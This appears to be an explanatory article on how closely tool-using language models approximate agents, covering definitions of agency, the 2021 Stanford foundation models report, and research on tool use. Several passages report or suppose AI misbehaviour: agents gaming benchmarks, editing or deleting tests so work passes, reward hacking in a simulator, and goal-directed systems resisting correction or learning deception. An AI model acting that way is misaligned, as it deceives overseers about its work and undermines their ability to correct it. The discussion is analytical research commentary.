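# Reasoning, planning and tool use in large language models: how closely they approximate agents

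## What makes behaviour agent-like, and in what ways can it be only approximate?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. When developers connect it to software that carries out what it writes, it can search the web, edit files, run code and work through tasks with many steps. Engineers call these systems AI agents. The name suggests that they have aims and act on them. Researchers disagree about how well it fits, partly because they have never agreed on what an agent is.

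Large language models are the main kind of foundation model. A 2021 Stanford report introduced this term for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

### How a language model comes about

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability goes to "Paris". Software then picks a token, usually a likely one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer text. In symbols, the model computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), and the probability of a whole text is the product of these terms. The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window.

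The probabilities come from pretraining. A model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. Developers feed it an enormous body of text and, at each position, compare its prediction with the token that follows. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. This is about 0.7 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe pretraining as learning about both language and the world. For instance, a model can predict the next line of a bug report more easily if it has learned which mistakes produce which error messages.

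A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question. Fine-tuning trains it further, for a much shorter time, on chosen examples, often requests paired with good replies. This can use the same arithmetic as pretraining, though some methods adjust every parameter and others only a few. After fine-tuning, the most likely continuation of a question is an answer.

In reinforcement learning, the learner gets a score instead of a text to match. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a cycle of observation, action and reward in which the learner comes to act in ways that raise its total reward over time. For a language model, the action is the text it writes. The model produces several attempts at a problem, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. A scoring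 program might, for example, run tests that a repaired program must pass. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, recent gains in ability come increasingly from post-training, the refinement done after pretraining.

### One task, three systems

Suppose a user makes a single request, to find out why a program's test fails and fix the problem. The program averages a list of numbers, and the test gives it an empty list and checks that it returns zero. The program crashes because it divides by the length of the list, which is zero.

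A pretrained model with nothing added treats the request as the start of a document. It might continue with a plausible repair, but it might as easily continue with a second item on a to-do list or a forum user's complaint that the test passed yesterday, because people also write those things after such sentences.

A chatbot, which is the same model after fine-tuning and usually reinforcement learning, replies to the request. If the user pastes in the code and the error message, the chatbot will probably explain the division by zero and write a corrected function. The user then copies the correction into the file, runs the test, and comes back if it still fails.

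A tool-using system works directly on files. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a coding assistant that, when asked to fix failing tests, might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. At each step the model still produces text, in a structured form that a surrounding program, the harness, runs as a command. The harness then returns the result to the model. According to Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the cycle continues until the model produces output with no tool call. This cycle lets the model use the test results from each edit to decide on the next, whereas a chatbot without tools gets that feedback only through its user.

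In this setting, an action is a step in which a system reads or changes its surroundings. In a 2025 post adapted from the book *AI Engineering*, Huyen separates read-only actions, such as opening a file, from write actions, such as changing it. A tool is software the model uses to perform actions. A goal describes a state to bring about, here a program that passes its test. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to reach that goal.

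Huyen defines a task as a goal together with its constraints. Without constraints, an agent whose goal is a program with no failing test could reach it by deleting the test. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make a similar point in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A cleaning robot scored on how much dirt it cleans up can get the highest score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

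### What counts as an agent

The field's best-known definition, from the same chapter, counts anything as an agent if people can view it as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and actuators to act on them. For software, keystrokes and file contents count as perception and text on a screen counts as action, so all three systems above qualify, including the bare text predictor. Russell and Norvig accept that even a pocket calculator could be viewed as an agent that displays 4 on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but say that doing so would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They meant the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

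Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted to distinguish agents from other programs. They objected that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, then every program is an agent. They required an agent to be part of an environment, to sense it and act on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and to affect by its actions what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally alter its next input and because it stops after each run. They counted an agenda as the system's own even if somebody else built it in.

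Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, defines an agent more strictly. An agent must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way. It must pursue goals through several planned steps and adapt those goals to the environment. It must also keep some representation of state between interactions. Simple chatbots don't meet these requirements. Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case because whether they qualify depends on the implementation. For example, Anthropic notes that every new Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window, and that the harness can load notes saved from earlier sessions.

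Most definitions of an agent also include autonomy, a word with at least two meanings. For Russell and Norvig, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perceptions. Their example is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and comes out to drag the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp repeats the dragging step, and will do so dozens of times without changing its plan. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the word to mean the capacity to act without outside direction, and in that sense the wasp is highly autonomous.

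*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026), the broadest recent survey of criteria and measures, treats agency as a matter of degree. It sorts the literature under five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, meaning consistency of memory, context and intent over time. It also shows that the leading companies still define agents differently. OpenAI defines them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A fixed script that calls a model at five set points and delivers a repaired program would seem to meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

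Three cases show how much the definitions differ. Franklin and Graesser count the thermostat as an agent, and so do Roli's slides *Intelligent agents*, which are based on the textbook. Most of the other verdicts below come from applying each definition's wording to the case.

| | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Bent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Agent | Agent, at the bottom of the range | Not an agent: no multi-step plan |
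| Chess program | Agent | Agent while a game lasts | Doubtful: it plans, but toward one fixed target |
| Coding assistant | Agent | Agent while a task lasts | Agent if its record of the situation persists |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate several systems on scales from 0 to 5, including AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that can stand in here for a chess program. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get a 3 for autonomy, but Claude scores higher on the complexity of the goals it can pursue (4 against 2), the range of tasks it can handle (3 against 1) and its power to affect the world (3 against 1). ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, matches Claude on range of tasks and scores one level lower on everything else. This suggests that language models could handle a wide range of tasks before they had tools. The scores are judgements from April 2025, not measurements, and newer models have long since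 overtaken the ones rated.

### Four ways to fall short

Whether a coding assistant is an agent therefore depends on the definition, and choosing one reveals little about what the assistant can do. It is more useful to ask whether its behaviour is agent-like, meaning that it looks like an agent's from outside, whatever produces it, and where it falls short. Behaviour can fall short in its results, its reliability, its independence, or in whether the system has goals at all. A system can fall short in one of these respects but not in others. For example, a chess program that reliably beats every human opponent without help has no shortfall in the first three, but its designers chose the goal of winning.

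The assistant falls short in results if it leaves the test failing, or breaks something else while fixing the program, where a competent programmer would have succeeded. The evidence comes from comparing its success rate on tasks with a checkable outcome with that of skilled people on the same tasks. On one scale in the compendium, from Morris and colleagues (2023), the "competent" level starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults. Success rates can overstate ability, however. Lassiter and Bent relay a warning from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's developers, who run a shared testing system, that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores and that evaluations seldom detect it. A passing test is better evidence when it comes with the trajectory, the full record of the attempt, which shows whether the assistant repaired the program or edited the test.

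Reliability is separate from success rate. Suppose two assistants each succeed on half of their attempts at a hundred repair tasks, but one repairs the same fifty programs every time while the other has an even chance on every program, every time. Users can learn which programs to give the predictable assistant. Telling the two apart requires running each task repeatedly. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a consistency score from Rabanser and colleagues (2026), which compares the variance of a task's pass-or-fail outcomes with 0.25, the largest variance such outcomes can have. Over many runs, a task with success rate p scores 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 1, 0.64 at p = 0.9 and 0 at p = 0.5. (The formula printed in the compendium divides by p(1 − p) instead, which would give every task with mixed outcomes about the same score. The description beside it uses 0.25.) The predictable assistant averages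 1 and the other 0. A system that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Reliability also needs to be tested under small variations, such as the same request in different words.

Dependence on others is harder to pin down because people and software can supply so many parts of the work. In the repair task, the user supplies the goal, whoever wrote the test supplies the check, and the harness runs the commands and condenses the record when the context window fills. Huyen points out that a person may also provide the plan, validate it or carry out some of it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks five user roles, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An operator does the long-term planning, while an observer can monitor the activity log but cannot intervene.

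It is debatable whether a harness counts as outside help, since human programmers need computers too. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an AI agent as a compound software system that includes one or more models. Under that definition, the harness is part of the agent, and only reliance on people counts as outside help. Anyone asking what the model itself contributes will define the agent more narrowly. Either way, the best evidence comes from removing support, whether by simplifying the harness or by withholding the user's plan or a ready-made test. Lassiter and Bent also list the human intervention rate, which tracks how often a supervisor has to step in. A high rate does not necessarily mean low capability, because developers can set a very capable system to ask permission before every edit.

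A system could do well on all of this and still have no goal of its own. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) separates two parts of self-direction, freedom from outside control and the generation of one's own goals. An assistant that works alone on failing tests has a good deal of freedom, but its overall goal came from the user. Bent's definition allows goals to come from outside, as does Franklin and Graesser's, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve their top level of goal complexity for systems that can generate their own. Human employees take goals from their employers and are still agents, though they also have their own reasons for taking the job.

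Experiments can at least show whether a system keeps a goal under pressure. A test by Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), included in the compendium, grades this from 0, for purely reactive behaviour, to 4, for goals that stay robust across contexts. At level 1, a system can restate its goal but is easy to redirect. Experiments can also show which goal the behaviour fits. Suppose the failing test wrongly expects the average of 2 and 4 to be 5. If the assistant's behaviour is directed at a working program, it will report the faulty test, but if it is directed only at passing the test, it will make the program return 5. However, a good enough imitation of a conscientious programmer would also report the test, so the experiment cannot by itself establish that the goal is the system's own.

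## What did the 2021 foundation models report say about goals, plans and action?

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, August 2021) is the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model". More than a hundred people worked on it. The leading language model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3, a text predictor with 175 billion parameters. It could do many tasks passably if the user described them in its input, known as the prompt.

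None of the report's 26 sections is about language agents, but at least eight contain remarks on goals, plans and action, mostly as asides or suggestions for future research. Different groups wrote different sections, and Bommasani and colleagues note that not every author holds every view in the text, so there is no single Stanford position on agents. Still, the passages are fairly consistent with one another.

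### Reasoning as search

Section 2.4, by Yuhuai Wu and seven co-authors, treats reasoning as a search for a sequence of steps that leads to a solution. Their example is proving a school theorem, that if sides AB and AC of triangle ABC are equal, then the angles at B and C are equal too. One proof starts by drawing a line from A that bisects the angle there and meets the opposite side at D. Triangles ABD and ACD are congruent because AB equals AC, both triangles contain AD, and the angles between those sides are equal. The angle at B therefore equals the angle at C.

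This proof is easy to follow but hard to find mechanically. At any step a system could add a perpendicular, a parallel line or a tangent circle, and every addition makes further ones possible. A Go player chooses from a finite set of points on the board, but a mathematician can bring in a theorem from another field or invent a new concept, so Wu and his co-authors call the search space unbounded. They see the same structure in writing programs and in drug discovery, where a chemist works back from a target molecule to simpler compounds much as a prover works back from a theorem to axioms.

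In many of these problems, a simulated environment such as a proof checker can show what remains to be solved after each step. The solver then picks the most promising line of attack and proposes another step. A foundation model looks useful here because it can generate steps that aren't on a predefined list, and its probabilities can guide which steps to try first. For example, a six-step proof with 100 options at each step has a trillion possible sequences. If a model always ranks the right step among its top three, only 729 sequences need to be considered. AlphaGo had already shown that a neural network can guide a search in this way. The hope was that one model could do this across many subjects and apply what it learned in one to another.

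This is the closest thing in the report to how a coding assistant works. But a proof checker can establish exactly when a proof is complete, and few everyday tasks have a check that good.

Section 2.4.3 covers high-level planning, which the models lacked. People who write software or prove theorems often begin with a rough sketch and fill in the details later. Wu and his co-authors wrote that existing foundation models "are not trained to generate such high-level plans" and often only predict the next low-level step. In the triangle example, a high-level plan might be to find two congruent triangles, one containing each angle, while drawing the line AD is a low-level step. They named data as the obstacle, because records of high-level reasoning are scarce and difficult to collect outside a few limited settings. Some researchers hoped that a hierarchy of abstract steps would emerge during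 learning, but nobody knew whether that would scale to realistic problems.

This passage describes what developers had trained language models to do, not whether the models could plan. Models can sometimes do things they weren't specifically trained to do, as when GPT-3 added small numbers without specific training in arithmetic. Researchers have since tested directly whether models can plan without special training.

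### Goals in the training and goals in the text

Alex Tamkin, who wrote section 4.2 on training, observed that prompting draws on abilities that arise almost as an afterthought. He asked whether developers could instead make "the ability to understand and reliably carry out goals" part of the training objective. He had in mind a model that learns a wide range of abilities from raw interaction, either by acting or from records of action, without people labelling the data or constructing the tasks. He distinguished this from using reinforcement learning to adapt a finished model to one specific task. He offered the idea as an avenue for future study and did not predict that it would work.

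Section 4.9, which Tamkin wrote with Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx, discusses goals in the context of AI safety. For about a decade, researchers in that field had concentrated on reinforcement learning. They worried about reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. For example, a program for landing aircraft got a perfect score by applying huge forces that exploited a flaw in the simulator. They also worried that a system with a fixed goal would have reason to resist correction, because changing the goal would usually make the system less likely to achieve the original one.

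Tamkin and his co-authors thought that these worries might carry over, in a modified form, to next-token predictors, even though they maximise no reward. They wrote that foundation models trained only on prediction "can still be used in interactive and goal-directed ways", with or without additional reinforcement learning. They also thought that goal-directed behaviour might emerge without anyone optimising for it.

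The report's main argument for this concerns persuasive text. The training data contain a lot of writing by people who wanted something from their readers. To predict the next word of such writing well, it helps to work out what the writer is arguing for and what would support it. So training for prediction may produce a general ability to reason and construct arguments, which a suitable context, such as the opening lines of a fundraising letter, could bring out.

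The weakest step in the argument is the one from prediction to a general ability. A model can predict a good deal of persuasive text from stock phrases, and training favours anything deeper only to the extent that it improves the predictions, so the original's hedges ("may", "could") are appropriate. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a model would produce persuasive text when the context calls for it, not that the model would have its own reasons to persuade anyone. In a more vivid example from the same section, a robot that learns by imitating people in videos might try to knock out its operator if some of the videos show boxing matches. The punch would be goal-directed, at least in the sense that it copies movements whose purpose was to knock someone out.

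The Decision Transformer is a case where researchers aimed for goal-directed behaviour and still trained only by prediction. Its training data are trajectories, here sequences of situations and actions, and each one has its return written at the front. The return is the total reward that the attempt earned. The model learns to continue these sequences, so it in effect estimates

P(aₜ | R, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ),

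where R is the return, the s's are situations and the a's are actions. To get good behaviour, the user writes a high return at the front and lets the model fill in the rest.

Suppose the recordings show people walking through a maze, where they lose one point per step. Some attempts reach the exit in 10 steps and have a return of −10, while others wander for 50 steps and have a return of −50. If the sequence starts with −10, a model that has learned the pattern will produce moves like those in the short attempts, so it looks as though it is trying to get out quickly. The same model will wander if the sequence starts with −50.

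Tamkin and his co-authors point out that this method raises the reward-hacking problem again. If the recordings included the aircraft program's exploit, asking for a perfect score would likely reproduce it. The example also makes it harder to classify systems by how they were trained, because this system learns only by prediction but its user can still give it a target.

The report predicted more trouble from stronger forms of goal-directed training. Many agents learning together in a rich simulated world might develop deception and strategic planning, among other skills. The report also warned that existing models' abilities were hard to determine. GPT-3 was far better at addition when the user put commas in the numbers, and small changes in wording could have large effects on other tasks. Because nobody can try every prompt, failure under one prompt is weak evidence that a model can't do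 a task.

### Robots, memory and the absence of tools

The report describes an agent most clearly in section 2.3, where Siddharth Karamcheti and his co-authors imagined telling a robot to make breakfast. The robot needs a policy, a rule that takes the task and the current camera image and returns an action. The action changes the kitchen, the robot observes the result, and the cycle repeats until breakfast is ready. This meets Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. Karamcheti and his co-authors noted that language and vision researchers had not traditionally studied such closed loops, because they mostly worked with large fixed datasets. They thought robots would need new kinds of foundation models that learn from robot interaction, videos of people and other sources.

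The report also identifies specifying a robot's goal as a problem in itself. "Make breakfast" means fried eggs, toast and orange juice to one user, and idlis with sambar and filter coffee to another. The report suggests training models to turn a task description into a measure of progress, such as a reward function, which the robot could then use to learn.

Section 2.5, on interaction, is mainly about people who build or use applications. It briefly mentions an old design question, how much initiative AI agents should take and how much direct control users should keep, but does not explain how a language model would take initiative. Section 4.1, on model design, recommends keeping some knowledge in an external store, where developers can update a fact without retraining the model. Several systems already did this by searching a large collection of text for passages relevant to each input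 and supplying them to the model.

Such a store is an external resource, but it is not a tool in the sense that matters for agents, because the system is designed to search it whether or not the search would help. It also supplies facts about the world, whereas an agent on a long task needs a record of what it has already done.

These sections say almost nothing about language models calling tools, and they never describe the cycle of tool calls and results on which a coding assistant depends. The report describes all the parts of that cycle, with outside feedback in section 2.4, the loop of action and observation in section 2.3, and the external store in section 4.1, but it does not combine them for language models.

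### What would count as evidence

If a model behaves as though it has a plan or a goal, the easiest way to investigate is to ask it for its reasons. In section 4.11.2, John Hewitt, Armin Thomas and three co-authors discuss training models to produce an explanation along with each answer. They were sceptical because language models are "exceptional at producing fluent, seemingly plausible content without any grounding in truth", and their explanations could be just as ungrounded. For example, a coding assistant might write that it changed a function because the list can be empty. That might be a good reason for the change even if something else produced it. Bad explanations can also do harm, since people may trust an unsound model more if its explanations are convincing. They were raising a doubt, not reporting a finding, and researchers have since run experiments on whether a model's written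 reasoning matches what drives its answers.

In Section 2.6, Christopher Potts and five co-authors discuss what it would take for a model to understand language. They separate the question of what understanding is from how to tell that a system has it, and set out three views on the first question.

- On the internalist view, a system understands a sentence if the sentence calls up the right internal representations.
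- On the referentialist view, it understands a sentence if it is in a position to know what would make the sentence true.
- On the pragmatist view, nothing inside the system matters. Understanding consists in being disposed to use language in the right way, which includes drawing the right inferences.

For the internalist, understanding the sentence "the test fails on an empty list" requires something in the model that represents the list and its emptiness. The referentialist requires that the model can determine, given the program and the test, whether the sentence is true. The pragmatist requires only that the model reliably responds in suitable ways, for instance by inferring that a list with one item might still work.

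If the pragmatist is right, behavioural tests are the right kind of evidence, and the only difficulty is having enough of them. On the other two views, an unsophisticated model might pass because every test has gaps, and a model that has what the view requires might still fail, as the erratic effects of prompts on GPT-3 suggest. Potts and his co-authors therefore also call for structural methods, in which researchers probe a model's internal states for particular information, or alter those states and see whether the behaviour changes as it should.

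The chapter is about language and does not extend the scheme to goals, but the extension is natural. If having a goal just means acting in the right ways across enough situations, behaviour is sufficient evidence of one. But if a goal is an internal state that guides action, there is reason to examine the model's internals too, especially when good imitation could explain the same behaviour. Later attempts to measure goal-directedness involve the same choice between definitions.

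Potts and his co-authors also discuss a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A creature called O intercepts messages between two people and learns their patterns so well that it can pass for one of them. Bender and Koller argue that some situation will eventually expose the fact that O has never encountered the things the messages are about. Potts and his co-authors reply that O lacks information, which images, sound and sensor readings might supply. They tentatively conclude that scepticism about future models' understanding may be premature.

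### Marcus and Davis's reply

In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis (2021) first objected to the name "foundation model". Programmers can build on an operating system because it stores and retrieves files with almost perfect reliability, but GPT-3 did nothing as reliably. When they gave it a story about a thirsty person who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying. They wrote that there is "precious little" that large pretrained models in general "can do reliably".

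They were right about GPT-3, and the Stanford report had described similar lapses. But the report says only that models can be used in goal-directed ways and that such behaviour may emerge, and both could be true of an unreliable system. The objection has more force against the inference that a model that can be used to pursue a goal can also be left to pursue one unsupervised.

Marcus and Davis also accused the report of "magical thinking", meaning that it relied on hopeful phrases instead of arguments. They quote a phrase about "leverage for controlling the combinatorial explosion inherent to search" and present it as a failed answer to the problem of combining images, text and sound. The phrase comes from the summary of section 2.4 and is about search, and the full section explains how the leverage is supposed to work.

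The evidence for that explanation was thin, however, and Marcus and Davis made a good point about AlphaGo, which depended on a complex architecture that engineers had built specifically for searching game trees. Its success shows that a trained network can guide a search through one game, but not that a general model can guide searches through mathematics or chemistry. Marcus and Davis went further and saw no reason to think that foundation models could match such results "on their own", even in principle. But Wu and his co-authors wanted a simulator to give the model feedback, so that stronger claim doesn't apply to their proposal.

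Marcus and Davis also accused the report of neglecting earlier work, including what psychologists know about thinking. The planning passage is a partial exception because it cites research on human problem-solving going back to 1960. But it is strange that a passage about the lack of high-level plans never mentions classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a formally described starting state to a goal.

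Marcus and Davis's best-founded criticism concerned databases. They asked how a foundation model would work out what 1,256 Indian rupees are worth in Danish kroner. An assistant such as Siri looks up the exchange rate in an online database and multiplies. They wrote that foundation models were bad at arithmetic and "have no natural way to interface with databases". The retrieval systems in section 4.1 only partly answer this. They can find a relevant passage, but the question requires a current rate and an exact multiplication, and the report describes no general way for a model to request either. The objection was fair for the models of 2021, but it did not settle whether a surrounding program could do the lookup and the multiplication whenever the model requested them.

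Marcus and Davis do not discuss the emergence of goals. They list seven things that a general intelligence needs, including a running model of the state of the world, common sense and the ability to reason about human values. The list does not include planning or acting, although they give a domestic robot as an example of a system that must keep track of what is in the house. Their case is about results and reliability, and it does not address the arguments in section 4.9.

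### Claims that can be tested

- A model trained to predict text can be used in goal-directed ways, with or without additional reinforcement learning (section 4.9.1).
- Goal-directed behaviour can emerge in a model that nobody optimised for it (section 4.9.2).
- Small changes in a prompt can make a large difference to whether a model succeeds (section 4.9.2).
- A foundation model can guide search in open-ended problems, and what it learns in one domain helps in others (section 2.4).
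- High-level planning is a core difficulty for models that learn to predict the next low-level step, and a shortage of suitable data stands in the way of training it (section 2.4.3).
- A model's explanation of its own answer can be plausible without being true (section 4.11.2).

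## How does a model that predicts text come to use tools and act?

A language model acts only through its harness, the software that runs the tool calls the model writes and adds the results to the text that the model continues.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the surroundings such as the current folder, and the user's request. Each tool description gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments. For example, Codex's shell tool, which runs commands on the user's computer, requires a command and optionally takes a folder to run it in and a time limit.

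The model then continues the text. If the continuation contains a tool call, the harness parses it into a tool name and arguments, runs it, and appends the output or an error message. Simplified, the loop looks like this:

```
text = instructions + tool descriptions + request
repeat:
    output = model(text)
    text = text + output
    if output has no tool call: stop
    result = run(tool call), or an error message
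    text = text + result
    if text is near the length limit: text = summary(text)
    if time or steps have run out: stop
```

In the failing-test task, the text starts with the instructions, the descriptions of three tools (run, read and edit) and the request to find out why the test fails and fix the problem. The table shows an invented but typical continuation. At each turn, the model's input is the starting text and all earlier rows.

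| Turn | What the model writes | What the harness appends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | run: `pytest test_stats.py` | `test_empty FAILED: ZeroDivisionError, stats.py line 2` |
| 2 | read: `stats.py` | `def average(xs):` / `return sum(xs) / len(xs)` |
| 3 | edit: in `stats.py`, replace `sum(xs) / len(xs)` with `sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0` | `1 replacement made` |
| 4 | run: `pytest test_stats.py` | `1 passed` |
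| 5 | A message that the function now returns 0 for an empty list | Nothing, because there is no tool call |

The model generates a request to open `stats.py` at turn 2 because that filename appears in the error message just before it. A competent programmer would probably open the file next, so a model that is good at predicting records of such work will often produce a sensible action. But nothing in the basic loop checks that the task is done. If the model had written its closing message after turn 3, the loop would have ended with the repair untested.

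The model also keeps no memory between turns. Codex sends the whole history again each time, so the total text sent grows with the square of the number of turns. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, five turns require 15,000 tokens of input and a hundred turns require about 5 million. Bolin explains that OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation as long as the beginning of the text stays the same, so the computation needed to run the model grows roughly linearly instead.

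### From browsing commands to learned calls

Four months after the Stanford report, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a summary of the current state, including the question and part of the current page, and had to respond with a command, such as to search, follow a link, quote a passage or finish. Each step began with a fresh context, so the summary was the system's only memory.

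Pretrained GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands, so Nakano and colleagues recorded people using the browser about 6,000 times, mostly to answer questions, and fine-tuned the model to predict the commands they issued. They also trained a second model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The best system generated 64 answers and kept the one that the second model ranked highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A list of text commands and a few thousand examples were enough to connect the model to a search engine, although Marcus and Davis had objected a few months earlier that foundation models had no natural way to interface with databases.

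In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to act without further training by putting one to six worked examples in its prompt. Each example alternated between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text that changes nothing outside the model but stays in the context, where it can guide later actions. For comparison, they also tested examples without the thoughts and examples without the actions and observations.

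| Success rate (%) | HotpotQA: questions that need several Wikipedia passages | Fever: checking factual claims | ALFWorld: household chores in a text game | WebShop: buying a specified product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

ReAct did slightly better than acting alone on the question tasks and much better on the long interactive ones. (The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts. ReAct averaged 57% across all six and got 48% with the worst.) On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning alone. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of failures by hand and found that invented facts or thoughts accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors and often got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

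*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes *ReAct*'s explanation for the gains. It attributes success on tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples and the task, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, hurt performance. Resemblance can't fully explain *ReAct*'s advantage over acting-only prompting, because Yao and colleagues made the acting-only examples from the same recordings. But it suggests that the models of the time were partly copying a pattern, and that the prompt's writer supplied some of the competence.

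*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, produce most of its own training examples from ordinary web text. After seeing a handful of demonstrations for each tool, the model proposed places in the text where calling that tool might help. The researchers ran the calls, kept those whose results made the following text easier to predict, and fine-tuned the model on the text with these calls inserted.

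The rule uses the same penalty as pretraining. For a call at position i in a text x₁, …, xₙ, the loss when the model also sees some extra text z is

L(z) = −Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed from j = i to n.

The weights w are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the next five tokens and zero after that, so a call has to improve predictions almost immediately. L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but not its result. Schick and colleagues kept a call only if L⁻ − L⁺ was at least a chosen threshold.

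One of the paper's examples is a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 0.02 without a call, 0.05 if it sees the division without the answer, and 0.6 if it also sees the answer, 0.29. The penalties for this token are 3.91, 3.00 and 0.51. If the later tokens are equally easy to predict in all three cases, L⁻ − L⁺ is (3.00 − 0.51)/3, or 0.83, so the call passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 1.0. If the rule compared the call only with making no call, the score would be 1.13 and the call would pass both. The rule therefore excludes any improvement that comes from seeing the division alone. It filtered out many calls, leaving 3,680 calculator examples at a threshold of 0.5, 994 at 1.0 and 138 at 2.0.

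On three tests of completing factual statements, Toolformer beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 5 to 19 points, and also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. But Toolformer could make at most one call per input, a limit meant to keep it from calling tools in an endless loop, so it couldn't carry out the repair task. Its training rule, which keeps calls whose results help predict the next few words, also suits lookups better than write actions, because the result of a file edit seldom helps with that prediction, however useful the edit is.

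### Learning from whether the task succeeded

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from training on static examples towards reinforcement learning, in which models also have to learn when to act and how to recover from failures. In *ReTool*, a clear early example, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters to solve competition mathematics with a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs.

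The researchers first fine-tuned the model on solutions in which code replaced some of the hand calculation. In the reinforcement learning that followed, generation paused each time the model marked the end of a piece of code. An interpreter ran the code, and the output or error message was added to the text before the model continued. A program gave a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and −1 if it was not, regardless of whether the model used code or whether the code ran. Training then adjusted the probabilities of only the tokens the model had written. Excluding the interpreter's tokens kept the training stable and meant that the model did not learn to imitate the interpreter's output.

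The model solved 67% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, after 400 training steps. With only the initial fine-tuning, it solved 41%. A version that reasoned only in text reached 40% after 1,080 steps. After reinforcement learning, the model's solutions were also about 40% shorter, and it began to correct its code after error messages, although it received no specific reward for doing so.

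Longer tasks are harder to learn from because, if an attempt fails after twenty tool calls, a single score at the end does not show which call was the mistake. An alternative is to score each turn separately. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, found that poorly designed turn-by-turn rewards reduced performance by up to 14 percentage points. With better-calibrated rewards, a model with 30 billion parameters improved from 58.0% to 69.5% on simulated airline customer service. According to *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), reinforcement learning can also break the format of the calls by making the tokens that structure them far too probable, and alternating it with training on supervised examples helps to prevent this.

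Developers also need many environments for models to practise in, each with its own tools and automatic checks. Some now generate synthetic ones. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports training on 3,315 tasks across 526 such environments.

This training seems to help a model recover from mistakes more than it improves each action. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put a small model into identical situations before and after training. The trained version chose the better next action in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid with holes in it. But when the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, the trained version did better in about two thirds of cases. It also completed the programming task after such a mistake 38.5% of the time, compared with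 22.9% for the untrained version.

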